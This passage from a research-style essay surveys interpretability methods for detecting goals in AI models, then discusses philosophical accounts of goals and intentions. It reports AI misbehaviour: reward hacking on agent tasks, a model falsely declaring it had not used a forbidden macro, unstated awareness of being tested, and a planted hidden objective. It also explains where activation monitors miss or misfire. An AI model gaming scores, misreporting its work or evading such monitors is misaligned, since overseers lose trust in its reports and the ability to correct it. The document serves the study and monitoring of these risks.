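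Real descriptions contain many such mistakes. One, for a couplet about a carrot, quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check claims about the text and found that broad themes were right more often than specific details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so training to reduce the rebuilding error doesn't seem to encourage false claims in general, but it doesn't remove them either.

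A claim about the model's goal is much harder to check than a claim about the text, which an auditor can read. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activations don't contain. If the activations indicated only "test" and "wrong answer", the verbalizer could still write a plausible story about deceiving an examiner.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, often when the prompt contained no plausible cue. The researchers suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. They then found such examples.

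As another check, the researchers edited the description at the end of the line about grabbing a carrot, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making matching changes to other words, such as "habit" to "house". They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, though some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

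### Results on the planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model with the hidden objective, using an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The auditor could question the model and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. They trained both autoencoders on generic text that didn't include the invented Oxford documents.

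According to Anthropic, auditors who had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data found the explanation 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's activations. In a typical success, the auditing agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the descriptions of the model's activations, where this appeared as one of the "known reward model biases" or something similar. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

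This is a large improvement, but most audits still failed. If audits were independent, the chance that at least one of ten finds the explanation would be 72% to 80%. But someone auditing a model with an unknown goal would have ten different reports and no known answer to check them against.

Training data was still a better guide when the auditor knew where to look. Agents with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. The autoencoder did help these agents, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that either group found.

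Earlier work also helped the researchers choose which layer to study. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often described specific biases but never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers.

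A report counted as a success if it established that the model knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon. But a model can know what reward models prefer without aiming for high scores from them. A copy of the model that had learned from the Oxford documents, without the later training, would have much of the same knowledge but not the objective. Comparing descriptions from that copy with those from the finished model would help separate the knowledge from the objective, just as comparing two maze networks helps separate information about the cheese from information about the walls.

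### Other ways to look without labels

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself may make it easier to find a goal in the weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining. In models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, this helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The method requires a copy of the model from before the goal appeared, which may not exist if the goal developed gradually.

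Methods that put activations into words may also miss information that the model can't express. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a limited set of representations that a model can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Their technique finds the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. A habit in the automatic processing might affect the model's actions without appearing among those concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about hidden triggers, which a model may respond to but be unable to describe.

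### Detecting unstated beliefs about tests

So far, researchers have most often used natural language autoencoders to find out whether a model represents its situation as a test. This matters when looking for a goal, because a model that behaves well in an apparent test might behave differently elsewhere.

In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code, the descriptions showed signs of this awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

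The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the whole transcript if any of them referred to a test. With that many descriptions, even one false alarm per 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. In practice, the method flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both were about designing tests. It can also miss obvious cases. In a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model openly wrote that it might be in a test in more transcripts than the method flagged.

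In two further experiments, making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the flagged share, and adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations raised it. So the descriptions seem to reflect something in the model, but a figure of 26% is more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model actually represents its situation as a test.

### Probes for reward hacking

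If researchers suspect a particular kind of misbehaviour, they can create labels for it and go back to using probes. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task without doing what the people who set it wanted, for example by exploiting a bug in the tests. The interpretability company Goodfire looked for it in three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts on three common sets of agent tasks. Examples included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently.

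The researchers used a *difference in means* to find a direction in the models' activations that accompanies this behaviour. They averaged the activations for two sets of simple synthetic code examples, one with cheating and one without, and subtracted the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and a probe would score new activations by how far they point that way.

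Goodfire's probes caught some hacks that a language model missed when it read the agent's written reasoning. The probes also worked well on data they weren't trained on, so they are less likely to have merely learned a quirk of the synthetic code. As another check, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for passages that strongly activated the same direction. One was about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another was about a machine learning system that hid information in an image to use later.

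### The score or the kind of act

Goodfire's title suggests that a model "knows" when it is reward hacking. That is compatible with two quite different signals. One would represent the score as the target that the model is choosing actions to reach. The other would represent a kind of act, gaming a measurement, which the model might recognise whoever was doing it. They should be active in different situations:

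| Situation | Signal for the score as a target | Signal for gaming a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exploits a bug to pass the tests | active | active |
| The agent solves the task honestly because that scores best | active | inactive |
| The agent reviews cheating code that someone else wrote | inactive | active |
| The model reads about processor makers and speed tests | inactive | active |

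The internet passages match the last row, which suggests that the model is recognising a kind of act, since a model reading about processors isn't trying to get a high score on their speed tests. The same direction could still contribute to the agent's choice when it cheats, but showing this would require an edit, such as removing the direction to see whether the agent then solves the problem properly.

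Someone who wants to stop an agent from cheating may not need to know whether a probe detects the agent's goal or only the cheating. The difference matters more for predicting what the agent will do. A probe that detects only cheating would not flag a score-seeking agent as long as honest work earned the highest score. If a shortcut appeared, the agent would start cheating. The probe could detect it then, but couldn't have identified the agent's goal beforehand.

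There is some evidence of a representation closer to the score itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number when the formula was absent.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description at the end of the formula, and added the resulting difference to the model's activations at that one token. Odd answers became much more common, more so than with a random vector, and all the answers were still numbers. The edit changed what the model represented as earning a reward, and its choice changed to match, as we'd expect if the model was using that information to select its answer.

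But the model may have treated the formula as an instruction from the developer that took priority over the user's request. If so, the edit changed the model's representation of what the developer wanted, and doesn't show that the model pursues rewards in general. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

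A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview is more natural but less well tested. The model was told not to use a macro, used one anyway, and added a line of code declaring that it hadn't. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. The false declaration makes it plausible that the model was trying to mislead a grader, but it doesn't show whether the model was pursuing a high score or had learned a habit of covering up broken rules.

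### What companies use

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced a shift towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Anthropic's shift is partly because models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was representing when it acted.

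According to Lindsey, the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, where researchers had time to check the descriptions by other methods. Continuous monitoring is harder, partly because false descriptions are a problem for a monitor used to decide whether to stop an agent. It also requires a lot of computation. In May 2026, the autoencoder generated about 500 tokens to describe the activations at a single token, which made it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

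Probes need much less computation, since each one does only a small calculation per token. Companies first used them to detect people trying to misuse a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that look for attempts to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, for instance, but not for goals of the model's own.

Rare behaviour is hard to monitor even with a good probe. Suppose a probe catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If half the runs are bad, as in the Goodfire test with the fewest bad runs, about 95% of the probe's alarms will be correct. If only one run in 1,000 is bad, fewer than 2% of the alarms will be correct. A hidden goal that rarely affects behaviour would be closer to the second case, so a person or another system has to check the alarms.

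OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the agent's activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The system can tolerate false alarms from the probes as long as the later checks are better. The number of bad runs the probes miss is harder to determine, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

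## Judging whether a representation amounts to a goal or an intention

Anyone who reports that an AI "has the goal of getting high scores" or "intends to mislead its graders" is predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tested. Reports like these can mix up four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. *The network carries information about the target.* A probe has to decode the target better than it can from an untrained network and other controls.
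2. *The information guides action.* Researchers have to change the information and show that this affects the agent's actions more than an equally large random change does.
3. *The information functions as a goal.* Knowledge of where the walls are guides action too. Researchers have to show that the information specifies what the agent brings about, so that changing it sends the agent to a new target by whatever route that takes.
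4. *The agent intends the outcome.* The agent has to settle on the outcome, work out how to achieve it, and turn down options that conflict with it.

Probes and edits can show that an agent has certain information and that this information guides its actions. Whether it counts as a goal, or as part of an intention, is partly a philosophical question.

### The shopper and the detective

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a shopper with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything that goes into the basket. The two lists may be identical, but as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains, the detective corrects a mismatch with the basket by altering the list, while the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls a list like the detective's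 *descriptive* and one like the shopper's *directive*.

A pattern of activations that stands for square d2 could either record that the mouse is at d2 or direct it there. A probe would decode "d2" in both cases. If the mouse is actually at a2, a descriptive pattern should change to the one for a2 when the network next receives an image of the maze, whereas a directive pattern should stay the same while the mouse walks to d2.

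The maze network's cheese channels fit both descriptions. They change when the cheese moves, like the detective's list, and they guide the mouse to whatever square they mark, like the shopper's list. Millikan argues that many simple representations both describe a situation and direct action. A hen's food call means roughly "here's food" and "come and eat", and the chicks respond without first forming a belief about the food and then consulting a desire to eat. If a bee has a mental map and uses a mark for nectar only to fly to it, that mark is also both descriptive and directive.

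So it may be a mistake to ask whether channel 55 is more like a belief about the cheese or a desire to go to it. The question would have an answer in a network trained to approach the cheese when a light is green and avoid it when the light is red. The mouse would need the cheese's location for both tasks, so a channel that tracked it the same way under both lights would be descriptive. Whatever made the mouse approach or avoid that location would be directive.

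### What makes a state directive

Millikan's definition depends on *proper functions*. Roughly, a thing's proper function is what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type still exists. A representation is directive if its proper function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they produce the outcome it specifies. It doesn't have to succeed often. Blinking has the function of keeping things out of the eye, even though most blinks keep nothing out. Likewise, desires can have the function of bringing about what is desired even if most are never satisfied.

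Shea (2018), in *Descriptive and Directive Representation*, gives a related definition that also covers functions acquired through learning. An internal state has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C helps explain how the system performs its functions. Activating such a state would serve no purpose if C were already the case, whereas activating a descriptive state is useful because C is already the case or soon will be.

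A target differs from other information that guides action. Changing a network's representation of the mouse's position would change the next move, so the mouse's position guides action as much as the cheese's does. But the network uses the mouse's position because the mouse is already there, not because it needs to get there. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that theories like Millikan's make every representation directive as well as descriptive, because any representation that affects behaviour could count as an instruction to do one of the many things it might lead to. Shea replies that "do this, or that, or something else" is a poor explanation of how a system succeeds, so no state has that content.

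Under Shea's definition, an agent's goal can differ from what training rewarded. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting coins, but it got them by moving right. A state that makes the agent move right would have the content "move right", because moving right is what the state produced and why training preserved it. The agent need not also have a state with the content "get the coin".

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets a higher standard, counting a directive state as a representation only if it could bring about its outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex can represent grasping because it produces different finger and arm movements for different objects. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract in only one way is just a trigger. Ward also denies that the arms of a Watt governor, a mechanical speed regulator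 for steam engines, represent how far the valve should open, since they can move the valve in only one way.

In the small thermostat network, a positive value of h₁ only turns on the radiator, so it is a trigger. The set point can bring the room to 20 degrees through either the radiator or the air conditioner, so it is more plausibly a directive representation.

A difficulty is that we can always describe behaviours more finely. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these are different behaviours, the heart has several ways of circulating blood and might count as representing that outcome. Ward suggests two replies. We could use the purpose of the explanation to decide which differences matter, but then whether something is a representation would depend on who is explaining it. Or we could count only differences that matter to the part of the system that uses the state, though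 those may be just as hard to identify.

### Belief, desire and commitment

According to Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, people's reasons for acting are also causes of their actions. Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that, on this theory, a reason consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, and a related belief. For example, a woman raises her arm because she wants a cab and believes that doing so will signal one.

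This suggests two experiments on a network. If researchers change only its representation of the world, such as where the walls are, it should take a new route to the same target. If they change only the target, it should use the same knowledge of the walls to reach the new one. A network that passed both tests would have something like beliefs and desires that are separate from each other.

The desire and belief also have to cause the action in the right way. Suppose a robot represents a smashed vase as its target, and this representation happens to overload a circuit, making the robot's arm jerk and smash the vase. The representation caused the outcome it specifies, but the robot didn't smash the vase intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Activation edits can mislead researchers similarly if they produce the expected action by activating normally inactive parts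 of the network.

Davidson at first expected to explain intending to do something easily in terms of acting with an intention. He later found it the hardest of the concepts to explain and came to see it as the basic one. Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argues that an intention includes a commitment that a mere combination of beliefs and desires lacks. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He no longer asks whether to go, but he has to work out how to get to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine without weighing its merits, because he has planned to meet a friend that afternoon, and compares only the cab and the bus.

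An intention also resists reconsideration. If Bratman learned of some small advantage in staying another night, he could reasonably stick to his plan without rethinking it, even though rethinking it might change his mind. Thinking takes time, and other people's plans depend on his. People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider, and mostly rely on habit to recognize when a change is important enough.

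*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. One component looks for ways to carry out the agent's existing plans. A *compatibility filter* discards options that conflict with those plans before the agent spends time comparing them, and an override lets through conflicting options that seem important enough. If the override is too sensitive, the plans save little effort, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent ignores important changes. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) similarly describes an agent's commitment by specifying when the agent can drop a goal.

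Researchers could test for commitment by opening a shortcut while an agent is on its way. A planner that recalculates the best route at every step will take the shortcut even if it saves only one step. A committed agent might ignore a saving of one step but change its route to save ten. It should also spend less effort on options that conflict with its plan, and researchers might be able to see this difference in its activations.

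An agent without commitments is not necessarily safer. The model predictive controller described earlier makes a new plan at every step and commits to none of them, but it still pursues its target as long as it runs. Whether an agent has a goal may therefore matter more for predicting where it will end up than whether it has intentions.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett holds that anything really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in great detail by treating it as a rational agent. He calls this method the *intentional stance*. We work out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. On this view, nobody has to find a goal inside the agent to conclude that it has one. Dennett distinguishes this method from the *physical stance*, which uses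 a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, which assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring.

On this view, whether an agent has a goal is still an objective matter. Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that we can detect only by adopting the intentional stance and checking how well it predicts behavior. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness uses much the same idea, scoring a target by how well it predicts an agent's actions.

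Dennett applies the intentional stance widely, to clams, chess programs and a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a restriction. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all of those cases and no others. A desire for food therefore explains something that the mechanisms don't. For a simple thermostat, one mechanism covers every case, so describing what it wants adds little.

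Shea similarly argues that we could describe a rifle's firing pin as representing that someone has pulled the trigger and instructing the cartridge to fire, but this only relabels each step of the mechanism. Describing a system in terms of goals adds to the explanation when many different inputs and movements lead to the same outcome.

The main objection to relying on behaviour is that systems can act alike and still differ internally in ways that affect what they do later. Shea discusses a monkey that has learned to choose the bucket with more objects in it. Several procedures could produce the same choices, but there is a fact about which one the monkey's brain uses. A monkey that compared total volume instead of number, for example, would choose wrongly if a few large objects in one bucket had more volume than many small ones in the other.

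Trained agents make this problem worse. Dennett's starting rule is to attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its purpose. For the CoinRun agent, that would be a desire for the coin, which predicted its behaviour throughout training but failed when the coin moved. Dennett could fairly reply that the agent's behaviour in new levels was part of the pattern all along, and that the observer hadn't seen enough of it. Differences inside an agent therefore don't refute his view as long as they eventually show up in behaviour. But an overseer needs to know about them before then, and evidence from inside the network may be the only way to find out.

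### Rajcic and Søgaard's case against objective goals

Rajcic and Søgaard give three main arguments that no measurement of behaviour or of a network's internals can objectively establish that a system has a particular goal. In their view, a measurement shows only how well some formal model fits the system.

One problem is *grain*, the level of detail in the description of a goal. One description may list n facts that must be true for an agent to succeed, while another adds one more. For example, a tennis player may be trying to win a match, to win it by a certain margin or to win it within a certain time. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell which description is right, and that these ambiguities multiply outside toy examples. If the goal is to obtain cheese, it is unclear whether legal ownership of the cheese would be enough.

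They also point out that different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and that one system may contain several. A probe that has learned what a goal looks like in one network may therefore fail in another. A goal also doesn't have to be completely inside the agent. A mouse may learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow", because the yellow thing in its environment is cheese. They cite research in which mice's brains seemed to track progress through a task instead of a particular goal.

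Rajcic and Søgaard tried to recover goals from networks directly. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then tested whether linear and non-linear probes could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable test, both kinds of probe did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of probe could explain this result, but they think the better explanation is that networks don't encode goals directly.

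### What raw weights can hide

Raw weights are an unusually difficult place to look for a goal. Suppose a linear network has two inputs and one hidden unit, and its output is v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Task A requires the output x₁, and task B requires x₂. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves the output unchanged, so each task has at least two solutions:

| Task | w₁ | w₂ | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
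| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | x₁ |
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 | x₁ |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | x₂ |
| B | 0 | −1 | −1 | x₂ |

No linear probe on these three weights can classify all four networks correctly. The weights of the two A networks average to zero, as do those of the two B networks, so any linear probe must give both pairs the same average score. But the task is easy to recover by multiplying w₁ and w₂ each by v, which gives (1, 0) for both A networks and (0, 1) for both B networks.

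A non-linear probe could learn this multiplication, but the problem grows quickly with the size of the network. With ten hidden units, there are about 3.7 billion ways to reorder the units and reverse their signs without changing what the network does. A training set of 1,000 examples would cover only a tiny fraction of them. If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had hidden layers, this could explain the result even if the goals were present. If they had none, the result is more puzzling, because the weights would directly specify the boundary between the two clusters.

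Activations don't have the same problem within a single network. The hidden unit's activation is x₁ in the first network and −x₁ in the second. A probe trained on the first would give reversed answers on the second, but it would work perfectly on new inputs to the first. The maze results come from probes trained separately on each network, so they don't depend on different networks representing the cheese in the same way.

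The outputs also distinguish the tasks. Given the input (1, 0), both A networks output 1 and both B networks output 0. If these networks seemed to have no identifiable task in an experiment, that would therefore show a limitation of the probe.

The experiment is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build a universal detector that finds goals in the weights of unfamiliar networks. It is much weaker evidence against comparing related networks. The retrained copies of the Craftax agent all started from the same weights, so their units probably still corresponded, and researchers could transfer a new target by copying a small share of the weights. The experiment has little bearing on run-time target information, and its networks only sorted points into groups and didn't act to bring anything about.

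### Does grain make goals arbitrary?

Descriptions of a goal that differ only in how specific they are are often compatible. A player who is trying to win within an hour is also trying to win, and neither description fits a player who is trying to lose. But "the cheese" and "the top right corner" are competing descriptions of the mouse's goal, because the mouse would go to different places depending on which it was seeking.

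Researchers can test a difference in grain when it affects behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' line-seeking agent usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, which showed that "something yellow" described its target better than "a diagonal line". This case is very close to Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse that looks only for something yellow.

Some questions about how finely to specify a goal may have no answer. Nothing in the maze network's training or behaviour seems to determine whether its target includes legal ownership of cheese. Egan argues in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that the internal states that represent things are real, but the content we assign to them depends partly on our purposes. On this view, it is a fact that setting one activation in channel 55 redirects the mouse, but whether we call the channel's content "cheese here" or "destination here" depends partly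 on what we want to explain.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a finding about a goal is incomplete unless it describes the goal and the situations it covers. "This agent wants the gem" leaves out which gems and where. Others can check a more specific claim, such as "This agent goes to yellow objects rather than red ones in mazes of this kind." But uncertainty about the finest details doesn't make it arbitrary to say that an agent prefers yellow objects to red ones. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, though they admit that people's use of AI may change faster than the simulations.

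### Applying the four claims

The Sokoban network comes closest to having intentions in Bratman's sense. It can stick to a longer route that it has already mostly planned, much as a person might keep to an earlier decision, but this could be mere inertia. It can also revise its plans, but nobody has shown that it weighs the benefit of a change against the effort of reconsidering.

For the language model in the text grid, the behaviour is stronger evidence of a goal than the activations are. But the experiment can't show whether the model would keep to a plan, because the model starts afresh at every step.

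| System | Carries information about the target | The information guides action | It functions as a goal | The agent intends the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a radiator and an air conditioner | Yes, in its biases | Yes. Editing the biases changes the temperature at which the room settles | Yes, in a minimal sense, though calling it a goal explains little that the mechanism doesn't | No. It has no plans to keep or options to rule out |
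| Maze network | Yes. Probes decode the cheese's location better than in comparison networks | Yes. Editing one activation can redirect the mouse | Partly. The mouse takes different routes to marked squares, but less reliably far from its usual path | No evidence of a plan that it keeps |
| Sokoban network | Yes. Its planned routes lead to the goal squares | Yes. Editing a planned route changes the pushes | Probably. It builds new routes to the same kind of target, but nobody has given it a different kind | Weak evidence. It keeps and extends plans, but may do so through inertia |
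| Language model in a text grid | Yes, roughly, though researchers reported no comparison with an untrained copy | Yes for the grid in the prompt, but not shown for the particular activations that the probes read | Yes for the agent's behaviour, but nobody has found the internal state responsible | Unknown. The experiment gave it no record of earlier decisions |
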